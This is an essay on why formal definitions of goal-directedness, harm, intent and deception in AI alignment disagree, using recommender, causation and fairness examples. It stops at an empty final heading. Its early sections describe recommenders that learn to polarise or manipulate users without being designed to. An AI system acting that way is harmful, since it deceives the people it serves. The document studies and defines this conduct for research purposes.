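# When formal definitions of goal-directedness, harm, intent and deception disagree

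## What it means for two formal definitions to disagree

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, use the concepts of goal-directedness, harm, intent and deception to describe how such systems go wrong. Over the past decade, they have developed several mathematical definitions of each concept, and these definitions sometimes give different answers about the same system.

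In a hypothetical case, a recommender system (the program that chooses what appears in a person's news feed) shows a user a false headline saying that her bank is about to fail. She believes it, clicks to read more, and pays a penalty to take her savings out of a fixed-term account. Two engineers could know every number inside the recommender and still disagree about whether it pursued a goal, harmed her, intended to harm her, or deceived her.

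Alignment researchers want definite answers because they hope to check for these things before a system reaches the public, and perhaps to train against them. A recommender can mislead people without anyone programming it to. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation in which a standard learning algorithm came to polarise users with its early recommendations because this made its later ones succeed more consistently. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues ask similar questions about real recommenders: whether the system has an incentive to change people, whether it intends to, whether they notice, and whether it harms them. They found existing definitions of manipulation either too vague to implement or hard to apply across domains. They conclude that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can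 rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people even when their designers didn't intend it.

### What a formal definition does

A formal definition is a mathematical definition that gives a verdict or a number for any system its framework can describe. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this sort of work explication, which means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that can serve in its place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, he wanted the replacement to be exact, similar enough to the old concept to preserve many of its uses, fruitful in stating theories, and as simple as those requirements allowed. He thought a concept could have several acceptable replacements for different purposes. Disagreement between definitions is therefore less of a problem than it may seem, but that doesn't much help a company that has to report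 whether its product deceived people.

Two definitions of one concept are inequivalent when they classify at least one case differently. For example, one definition of deception might require that a signal leave someone with a false belief and that its sender profit, while a second also requires that the sender intended the false belief. The two agree about most ordinary lies. But if a user clicks on a headline for its photograph and incidentally picks up a false belief, and the sender profits from the click, the headline is deceptive under the first definition but probably not under the second. Published definitions differ in roughly this way. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) requires false beliefs and a benefit to the system, while the definition that *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) takes from Ward and colleagues requires intent, and so excludes accidental misleading.

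How much such a difference matters depends on the case. Almost everybody agrees that a falling stone is not an agent, a system that acts toward goals, so a definition that counted it as one would be less plausible. The definition could still be acceptable if it benefited science enough to justify the exception. Carnap allowed an explication to overturn even clear cases when science gains by it, as when biologists stopped classifying whales as fish.

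The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance predicts a system's behavior by treating it as rational, with beliefs and desires, while the physical stance uses the laws of physics and the way the system is built. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two on examples of Dennett's. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help, because one would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is harder to classify, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple, so neither stance is better. For the neural network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo, the mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. This is true even when the network only reacts to the board and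 doesn't look ahead.

A modern recommender looks more like the Go network than the thermostat, and assuming that it wants clicks is a useful way to predict what it does. Definitions disagree about whether that usefulness is enough for it to have a goal. If two definitions disagreed only about thermostats, the disagreement would matter little, because ordinary usage leaves that case open and an explication may settle it either way.

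Some definitions return a number. Orseau and colleagues compute a probability that a system is an agent, so their thermostat can score near 0.5. Suppose one measure gives the recommender 0.6 and another gives it 0.9. If the two rank every system in the same order, they may differ only in scale, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but applying the same cut-off to both can produce different verdicts. If they rank systems differently, no rescaling will make them agree.

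### The recommender as a causal model

Definitions of harm, intent and deception for AI systems mostly start from a causal model: a set of variables with equations or probabilities that say how each depends on its causes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a recommender as one of their main examples, with posts that affect a user's opinion and an opinion that affects her clicks. A toy version for the bank headline needs four variables: the headline $H$, which is false or accurate; the user's belief $B$ that her bank is failing; her click $C$; and her loss $L$. Suppose that 30% of users are credulous about banks, that 10% are curious enough to click on anything, and that the two traits are independent. Then:

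- $B = 1$ if $H$ is false and the user is credulous, and otherwise $B = 0$;
- $C = 1$ if $B = 1$ or the user is curious, and otherwise $C = 0$;
- $L = B$, so that believers lose money and nobody else does.

An auditor with the platform's logs can count how many of the people who saw the false headline lost money. If the recommender picks its audience so that 80% of them are credulous, the answer is 80%, but this is only a correlation. An intervention sets a variable by hand and lets the effects follow. In this model, 30% of users lose money if everyone is shown the false headline, and none do if everyone is shown the accurate one. A counterfactual states what would have happened in this very case had something been different. The woman in the story lost money, so in this model she must be credulous. If she is still credulous but sees the accurate headline instead, she keeps her savings. The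 false headline therefore certainly cost her money, although it costs a random user money with probability 0.3. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) sorts the measures that auditors apply to recommenders into associational, interventional and counterfactual ones. Definitions can differ in the same way, so one that relies on interventions and one that relies on counterfactuals can give different numbers from the same equations.

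To represent a system that acts for a reason, the modeller turns the causal model into a causal influence diagram by marking some variables as decisions and others as utilities. Here $H$ is the recommender's decision and $C$ is its utility. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. In this example it assigns 1 to a click and 0 to no click, and does not include the user's loss. A policy is a rule that maps what the system observes to its actions, such as "show the false headline to anyone who has clicked on alarming financial news before". Once the modeller specifies a policy, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model again, and interventions and counterfactuals work as before. Always showing the false headline gets 37 clicks per hundred users, compared with 10 for always showing the accurate one.

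The diagram also helps to separate effects that serve the objective from side effects. Everitt and colleagues prove that a system can have an incentive to control a variable, as a means to its utility, only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The user's belief lies on such a path, but her loss does not, so her loss is a side effect, however large. An incentive also differs from an intention. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system with too little data or training may never act on an incentive it has.

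### Three diagnoses

Suppose also that the user would have read the same false headline on a rival platform if this recommender had shown her something else. Under a definition that compares her with how she would otherwise have fared, the recommender did not harm her, because she would have lost the money anyway. It did harm her under a definition based on what actually caused the loss.

Harm may be a confused concept, one whose accepted rules contradict one another. Many people would accept that an act harms someone only if she would have been better off without it. Many would also accept that a platform cannot excuse itself by pointing to a competitor that was ready to publish the same story. In this case the two rules conflict. If both belong to the concept, no definition can keep both, and researchers have to decide which to give up.

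Another reading is that "harm" names several distinct concepts, each coherent and useful. Two researchers with different definitions might then be having what Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a verbal dispute, in which both sides agree on the relevant facts and differ only over the language for them. A rough check is to have them discuss the case without using the word "harm". If they agree that the headline caused the loss, that the loss was coming anyway, and that the platform does or does not owe the user compensation, they have nothing left to argue about, and a regulator need only specify which concept it means. If they still disagree about the compensation, the dispute was at least partly substantive.

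Harm may instead be a single concept that nobody has adequately defined yet. Both definitions would then be provisional, and a better account of "how she would otherwise have fared" might get this case right along with the rest. If so, it would be sensible to keep looking for a better definition and to be slow to write either of these into law.

The same pair of verdicts fits all three diagnoses. Even a contradiction between accepted rules doesn't prove confusion. Carnap, for example, traced a contradiction about what it means for evidence to confirm a theory to two notions that shared a name.

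### Different settings, or a different model

Two people can reach different verdicts on the same case even if their definitions agree or they use the same definition. They may have modelled the case differently or chosen different values for a free parameter, which is an input that the definition leaves to the user. These explanations need to be ruled out before concluding that the definitions disagree.

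Two auditors could agree on a definition of harm and still reach opposite verdicts because they chose different baselines. Suppose both define harm as leaving the user "worse off than she would have been without the recommender". Carroll and colleagues list some candidates for that baseline: random posts, posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all. She came out worse than she would have with a feed that carried the accurate headline, but no worse than with a competitor that showed the same false story. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) makes this choice explicit by having designers specify "safe shifts", changes in users' preferences that the designers are willing to accept, such as those that would have occurred without the system's interference.

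The choice of variables can have a similar effect. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure for finding out from experiments which variables in a system are decisions and which are utilities. It warns that if the true utility is missing from the model, the procedure will label its direct causes as utilities instead. In the toy model, the headline acts on the user's belief, which in turn affects clicks. An analyst who forgot to include clicks would therefore conclude that the recommender's goal is the false belief itself, a much more sinister finding that results from the omission. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) gives another example of a missing variable. Alice and Bob click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The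 recommender's records of them are identical. A diagram with no variable for why they clicked treats them as the same user, though the next political article may affect them quite differently.

Two papers can reach different conclusions from the same diagram because they use it to describe different systems. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. Their diagram has no path from the recommender's decision through the user's changed opinion to the recommender's utility, so they concluded that the recommender has no incentive to manipulate opinion. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on where the user model came from. If engineers fitted it to past click data, as they commonly do, then a change in how people react to content would change the predictions and therefore the policy. The recommender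 would be adapting to the way it influences people, which is Kenton and colleagues' test for goal-directed influence. They grant that Everitt and colleagues probably had another kind of user model in mind, and the original paper does specify predictions of what the user would click before the feed had changed her.

The boundary of the system is also a modelling choice. Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with its designers, who would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. They treat most trained AI systems the same way, with the finished policy generally failing the test and the training process passing it. So the answer to "does the recommender pursue a goal?" may be no for the version that was running when the user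 saw the headline, but yes for that version plus the process that keeps retraining it.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that choices like these are unavoidable. On their account, any attribution of agency depends on where one draws the system's boundary, which causal variables one uses, what one counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour one counts as adapting. The third choice matters because every system's behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees, for example, fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have yet to define a frame precisely or provide a proof. It also leaves room for real disagreement, because two definitions can share all of these choices and still return different verdicts. This suggests fixing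 the model and then the parameters, running both definitions, and looking for a diagnosis only if the verdicts still differ.

Sometimes the disagreement only moves to the choice of parameter. Carroll and colleagues note that the choice of baseline can hide a value judgement. If users left to themselves would have drifted toward a political extreme, that drift is not obviously the right standard for judging a recommender. When two people share a definition of harm but cannot agree on the baseline even after learning all the facts, they still disagree about harm, and the three diagnoses then apply to the baseline.

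## What disagreement between definitions has shown in other fields

Logicians, philosophers and statisticians have also faced rival formal definitions of the same word. Some of those disputes ended long ago and others continue. They give a rough idea of what to expect when a concept is confused, when one word covers several concepts, and when nobody has defined a concept properly yet.

### Computability

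In the 1930s, several mathematicians wanted to know whether some problems have no mechanical solution. To prove that a problem has none, they needed an exact definition of what a mechanical procedure can do. Until then, "computable" had meant roughly "what a person could work out with pencil and paper by following rules", which was too loose to prove much about.

The definitions look nothing alike. Kurt Gödel, using an idea of Jacques Herbrand's, defined the general recursive functions, whose values follow step by step from a set of equations. Alonzo Church used the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and calculating means substituting one expression into another. Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, according to a finite table of rules.

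Turing machines, the lambda calculus and general recursion define the same class of functions, though they could easily have disagreed about some function. Turing showed in 1937 that his machines can calculate every function the lambda calculus can define, and that every function they can calculate is general recursive. An earlier proof had shown that the lambda calculus can define every general recursive function, so together these results proved that the three definitions are equivalent.

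An earlier candidate, the primitive recursive functions, had failed. These are, roughly, the functions a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is known in advance. In 1928 Wilhelm Ackermann published a function that a person could plainly compute by following rules, but that grows too fast to be primitive recursive. Mathematicians accepted the counterexample, and the general recursive functions include it. When a concept is unfinished, we should expect people to agree about the counterexamples, repairs to deal with them, and researchers with different starting points to reach the same verdicts, as happened here.

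In 1948 Turing reported that logicians agreed on his machines as the correct rendering of "purely mechanical", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*. They could not have proved this, because, as the logician Juliette Kennedy notes in *Gödel's Turing*, no mathematical proof can establish that a formal definition fits an informal concept. Mathematicians can prove that two formal definitions are equivalent, but equivalent definitions could in principle share a mistake. This seems less likely when one began with equations and another with a machine.

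Equivalent definitions can also capture different concepts. *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure* (De Benedetto, 2021) distinguishes two notions of calculability, one that goes back to Turing's informal analysis and one to Andrey Kolmogorov's. The difference doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know which functions are calculable. Alignment researchers have a more serious problem, because their definitions give different verdicts on the same cases.

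### Actual causation

The history of "cause" is much less tidy. Lawyers use a but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Her throw fails the test because the bottle would have shattered anyway, but we still want to say she broke it.

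The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition in 2001 that handles this case, and they revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, revised it again. Later researchers have used this machinery to define harm. All three versions ask whether the outcome depends on the suspected cause once one holds certain other variables in place, and they differ over which values one may hold them at. The 2015 version has the simplest rule. $X = x$ is a cause of an outcome if:

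- both $X = x$ and the outcome actually happened;
- there is a set of other variables $W$, possibly empty, and an alternative value $x'$, such that changing $X$ to $x'$ while holding $W$ at its actual values prevents the outcome;
- $X = x$ contains nothing superfluous (it may combine several events, and dropping any of them must break the second condition).

If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit the bottle and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same test doesn't count Billy's throw as a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whether or not he throws. The older versions reach these verdicts less directly, by letting us suppose that Billy never threw and then adding conditions to keep his throw from counting as a cause too.

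Counterexamples led to the revisions of this definition of causation. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills a prisoner with C's own gun. Hopkins and Pearl noticed in 2003 that the 2001 version counts A's loading of the gun as a cause of the death, because if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner would have died only if A had loaded the gun. The 2005 version fixes this, but when a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, it wrongly counts the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, responded to such problems by adding assumptions about what normally happens. The 2015 version doesn't allow us to suppose that the coffee was poisoned when we test the antidote alone, so the antidote alone is no longer a cause, although the antidote and the absence of poison together still are.

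These repairs have partly converged. Halpern proves that all three versions classify every but-for cause as a cause, and that the older versions also accept anything the 2015 version counts as a cause or part of a cause. The latest revision has therefore removed doubtful causes and kept a common core. But the versions still disagree about some simple cases. If lightning and an arsonist's match both strike a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down, each counts as a cause under the older versions, while only the pair does under the 2015 version.

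Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. All three versions of the definition count the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival, even though it only cancelled a danger it had brought about. Halpern again needs assumptions about normality to avoid this verdict.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on the choice of variables. Suppose an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives as usual. No version of the definition counts the flip as a cause of the arrival if the model has one variable for which track the train took, but every version does if the model has separate variables for "took the left track" and "took the right track". Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that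 a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

The philosopher Ned Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), gives a reason to doubt that any repair will fully succeed. In his example, Suzy flies a bomber and Billy escorts her in a fighter. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. Suzy, unaware of this, bombs her target. The bombing would not have happened without Billy's shot, yet nothing physical connects the two. When Hall informally asked people whether the shot caused the bombing, their intuitions varied quite a lot.

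Hall traces the trouble to a conflict between principles of causation. The first is that if B would not have happened without A, then A is a cause of B. The second is that an unbroken chain in space and time connects causes to their effects, and no such chain connects Billy's shot to the bombing. The third is that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. The enemy pilot's alarm clock got him into the air, which led Billy to shoot him down, and the bombing depended on Billy's shot. The first and third principles together imply that the alarm clock helped cause the bombing, which is absurd. Hall finds the same kind of conflict between the principle that failures to act can be causes and the principle that whether a process is causal depends only on the process itself and the laws of nature.

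Hall keeps all five principles by assigning them to two relations, dependence and production. Suzy's rock produced the shattering, although the shattering didn't depend on her throw. The bombing depended on Billy's shot, which did nothing to produce it. The two relations usually occur together, so the difference is easy to miss. Hall admits that he has shown only that the principles conflict, and that dividing them into exactly these two groups is a working hypothesis.

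If he is right, the Halpern-Pearl revisions cannot converge on everything people mean by "cause". All three versions accept every but-for cause, so all three count Billy's shot as a cause, and so would any further revision that still accepted every but-for cause. People who use "cause" to mean production would still object, however many other counterexamples the revisions removed.

Philosophers haven't settled whether causation is one concept or several. Strevens reports in *Causal Reality* that many agree with Hall, but himself proposes a single underlying causal reality that people talk about at two levels. Kistler (2025) concludes in *Metaphysics of Causation* that no existing account provides a complete reductive analysis, though some help to distinguish several useful concepts of cause. After so many attempts, it seems somewhat more likely that there are several concepts of causation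 than that there is one still to be fully analysed.

### Fairness

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Reporters at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that among defendants with a high-risk rating, about the same share of each group reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the pattern ProPublica objected to follows from the property that Northpointe defended, given that the two groups reoffend at different rates. Her argument rests on an identity:

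$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot (1-\text{FNR})$$

Here $p$ is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the precision, the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. FNR is the miss rate, the share of reoffenders the program rates low-risk, and FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it rates high-risk.

The identity follows from the definitions of its terms. A share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the whole group are reoffenders with a high-risk rating. Multiplying this by $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ gives the share of the group who have that rating and don't reoffend, and dividing the result by $1-p$ gives the proportion of non-reoffenders who were rated high-risk.

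Suppose that the precision is 0.8 and the miss rate 0.2 in both of two groups, but that the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2. With 1,000 people in each group, the numbers are:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders rated high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as a similar person in group B. An engineer could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 without changing its miss rate, but then 160 non-reoffenders there would be rated high-risk, as would 160 reoffenders. Precision in group B would fall to 0.5, so people rated high-risk would have an 80% chance of reoffending in group A but only a 50% chance in group B. In the Florida data that Chouldechova analysed,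 the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With the precision and miss rate from the example, those base rates would give false positive rates of about 0.21 and 0.13.

The problem also arises when a program assigns each person a probability instead of a high-risk label. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) considered three conditions for such programs. Applied to reoffending, the first is that 30% of the people in each group who are given a 30% probability reoffend, and likewise for every other probability. The second is that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who don't reoffend do too. They proved that a program can meet all three only if it has enough information to predict perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates. Meeting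 them approximately requires coming close to one of those two situations. The result holds however the scores are computed, and they note that human decision-makers face the same criticisms.

The criteria are logically consistent, since they can all hold when base rates are equal, but the theorem shows that they conflict in most situations where anybody would want to use them. Someone could conclude that "fair" is a confused word, that it has several meanings, that full fairness is a coherent ideal that no risk score can reach under these conditions, or that none of these criteria defines fairness. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and notes that a program can satisfy a given criterion and still disproportionately harm a group, depending on how people use it.

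### Does a definition have to match intuition?

Many objections to definitions of causation rely on intuitive verdicts about cases, so it matters how much weight those verdicts deserve. Carnap gave them some weight, since similarity to the old concept is one of his four criteria, but gains in exactness or fruitfulness can outweigh it. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun, 2015) describes explication in two steps. The first is to clarify the old concept informally, with examples, and separate any different senses of the word. The second is to introduce a replacement with explicit rules for its use. The old concept can survive outside the theory. For example, a fishmonger can keep using the old concept of fish even though biologists do better with one that excludes whales.

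The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is imprecise, so stating them exactly may make them disappear. Both seem right about some cases. Little was lost when the definition of "fish" came to exclude whales, but Strawson's objection would be a good one if a company adopted a definition of deception that excluded everything its customers complained about.

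Sometimes people have no intuition for a definition to match. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in the 1940s that most empirical concepts have "open texture", meaning that however carefully people define them, a case can arise that the definition doesn't cover. He imagined an animal that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Ordinary use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether this animal is a cat. Open texture differs from everyday vagueness because people may apply the word without hesitation until the strange case arises. Two definitions can disagree about such a case without either being mistaken, and a steady supply of new puzzles doesn't show that a concept is confused.

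A definition may also be unable to match every intuition. The philosopher Matti Eklund argues that knowing how to use a word can dispose people to accept principles that cannot all be true. On his view, the word then means whatever comes closest to making them true. Kevin Scharp, another philosopher, argues that truth is an inconsistent concept. People accept that if a sentence is true, things are as it describes, and that if things are as it describes, it is true. These two rules lead to a contradiction when applied to "this sentence is not true". For technical purposes, Scharp would replace truth with two concepts, each obeying one of the rules.

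A contradiction can also come from treating two good concepts as one. Carnap found an example in the idea of evidence confirming a hypothesis. It seems plausible that evidence confirms any hypothesis that predicts it, and that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything that follows from it. Together, these principles imply that anything confirms anything. For example, the hypothesis that it rained today and the moon is made of cheese predicts rain, so rain confirms it. The hypothesis also implies that the moon is made of cheese, so rain confirms that too.

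Carnap resolved the paradox by distinguishing evidence that raises a hypothesis's probability from evidence that makes it probable, meaning above some threshold. Rain raises the probability of "rain and cheese" but leaves it tiny. The rule about predictions holds only for raising probability, while the rule about consequences holds only for making something probable, so no plausible principle has to be given up.

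### A test for telling the diagnoses apart

These precedents suggest what to look for in the definitions of goal-directedness, harm, intent and deception once we have checked that their disagreement doesn't come from the model or the choice of parameters.

| Diagnosis | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Confused concept | People accept principles that contradict one another, for the same purpose | Separating two senses of the word removes the contradiction |
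| Cluster of concepts | Families of definitions stay apart under repair, and each has its own use | People still disagree about a case after agreeing on the use they have in mind |
| Unfinished concept | Repairs leave fewer disputed cases, and independent approaches move toward the same verdicts | The same cases remain in dispute after every repair |

Convergence between definitions is easiest to recognise when someone proves them equivalent, as Turing did with his and Church's. Without a proof, agreement is stronger evidence of convergence when the definitions come from different people. Halpern wrote or co-wrote all three versions of the definition of causation, so the core those versions share is weaker evidence than the agreement between Turing and Church. A few revisions may also be too few to tell slow convergence from no convergence.

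The weakest part of the test is that incompatible principles are evidence for both confusion and a cluster. Hall found five principles in conflict and inferred two concepts of causation. Somebody persuaded by Eklund could infer one inconsistent concept from the same five principles. Scharp's proposal makes confusion and a cluster even harder to tell apart, because he would replace a confused concept with two clear ones. If researchers find two stable families of definitions today, they may have discovered two concepts that were there all along, or they may have created both from a single confused concept.

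The fairness debate is hard to classify. Much of it looks like a cluster, with different criteria suiting different purposes. Chouldechova notes that requiring equal shares of each group to receive a given rating suits hiring or admissions but is difficult to justify for predicting crime. A judge interpreting a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone, while a defendant who will not reoffend cares about the risk of a wrong rating. But ProPublica and Northpointe were assessing the same program, used in the same courts, and giving their two criteria different names would not determine which one a court owes to defendants. Their shared concept of fairness may be confused, or they may have a moral disagreement that no definition could settle.

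Evidence about how people used the word before anyone formalised it can help show whether it covered a cluster of concepts or a single confused one. If their judgements already varied with the purpose of the question, a cluster is more likely. If the same people accepted both principles for the same purpose and were surprised that they conflicted, confusion is more likely. In practice, either diagnosis is a reason to give the rival definitions separate names and state which one is in use. But people have to give up something they believed only if the concept was confused, because the concepts in a cluster can each keep their own principles.

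## Test cases for goal-directedness

Roughly speaking, a system is goal-directed if it acts in order to bring something about, rather than bringing it about by accident. Researchers have proposed at least three mathematical definitions of this idea. All three draw on Dennett, but they give different results in cases as simple as a rock stuck in a pipe. A fourth view is based more on what is inside a system than on what the system does.

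### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent rather than a device from its trajectory, the full record of its input and output at each step. They define a device as a rule that maps what has happened so far to the next output. An agent has a utility function and usually picks an action that is best according to that function, but picks some other action with probability $\epsilon$.

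An observer doesn't know which rule or which utility function to try, so the definition averages over many of them. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the candidate devices, with more weight on those that seemed more plausible beforehand. Let $M_g$ be the same average over the candidate agents. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives:

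$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{trajectory}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

One test case is a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation assumes that the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, which still allows about $10^{14}$ deterministic rules. The agent explanation assumes that it is trying to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times more probable under the device explanation. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent explanation was favoured by about 900 to 1. The agent explanation was also favoured when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon it could have reached in 36, because that balloon was hard to reach at all.

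In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back for a different one. The device explanation fits this path better by a huge margin if the list of candidate agents includes only agents that never switch goals. If the listed agents can occasionally switch, the agent explanation fits better by an even larger margin.

### Adaptation

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They think that watching what a system does isn't enough to tell whether it is an agent. One of their examples is a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. It would have been the same size if the pipe had been wider, so it doesn't meet the definition. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit does, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

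To make this precise, they pair every ordinary variable in a causal model with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three icy squares and chooses left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The corresponding mechanism variables are the mouse's policy, the slip probability, and the probability that the cheese is on the right.

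The mouse gets the cheese 70% of the time by going right and 30% of the time by going left. Suppose the experimenter lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 and gives the mouse time to learn this. Going left is now the better choice, so a mouse that wants the cheese will switch. It should also switch if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. If the experimenter moved the cheese only once, after the mouse had formed its habits, its failure to react would be uninformative because it had no chance to adapt.

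Something counts as a decision only if it responds to a change and stops responding once it no longer affects anything, since a mouse whose choice makes no difference has no reason to change it. A similar check separates means from ends. If the experimenter hands out cheese wherever the mouse stands, the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so its position was only a means of getting cheese.

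Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct diagram, but the proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change. A mouse that learned badly could want the cheese and still fail the test.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who helped develop the adaptation definition, later returned to defining goal-directedness in terms of prediction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

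A goal alone doesn't predict much, because a system may pursue it well or badly. They therefore consider every level of success. For each expected utility that the system could attain, they take the most random policy that attains it (the one with the highest entropy), so that they assume nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. These policies make up the set $\Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}$, and MEG uses whichever of them predicts the system best:

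$$\text{MEG}_{\mathcal{U}}(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}} \in \Pi^{\text{maxent}}_{\mathcal{U}}} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D} \left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\mathcal{U}$ is the utility function, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes before decision $D$, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options it has. The first logarithm is higher when predictions are better, and the second, which is subtracted, is the score a random guess would get.

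In one test case, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it with probability 0.8. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 otherwise. The best predictor based on this utility also gives a probability of 0.8 to the mouse moving toward the cheese, so the average log probability of its predictions is $0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A random guess scores $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is $0 - (-0.69) = 0.69$.

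MEG is zero for a system that chooses at random. It is highest for one that always takes the uniquely best option, and that maximum grows with the number of decisions and options. Doubling every payoff does not change MEG. MEG is also zero for any goal that the system cannot affect. If nobody knows the goal, one can take the highest score over a class of utility functions, but the class needs limits because every deterministic policy gets the maximum if the class includes the goal "do exactly what I did". For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text.

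Both MEG and the agent-or-device probability reward goals that predict well, but they can come apart even on the mouse. Suppose it makes 100 trips, with the cheese on each side 50 times, and that the candidate devices react only to which side the cheese is on. Neither paper does this calculation, but Orseau and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities:

| Mouse | Probability that it is an agent | MEG |
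|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| Flips a coin | 0.80 | 0 |

The 80% mouse's probability of being an agent keeps rising toward 1 as it makes more trips, because the observer becomes more certain, while its MEG stays at 0.19. It is more troubling that the coin-flipping mouse also looks like an agent. This happens because the agent explanation needs only one success rate, while the device explanation needs a separate rate for each side. Adding a coin-flipper to the candidate devices, with half of their total weight, lowers the mouse's probability of being an agent to about 0.2.

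Kenton and colleagues anticipated this kind of problem. They object that when a system has only a few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, the description of what it does is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it much. A definition based on short descriptions therefore gives little basis for judging whether such a system is goal-directed.

### What is inside the system

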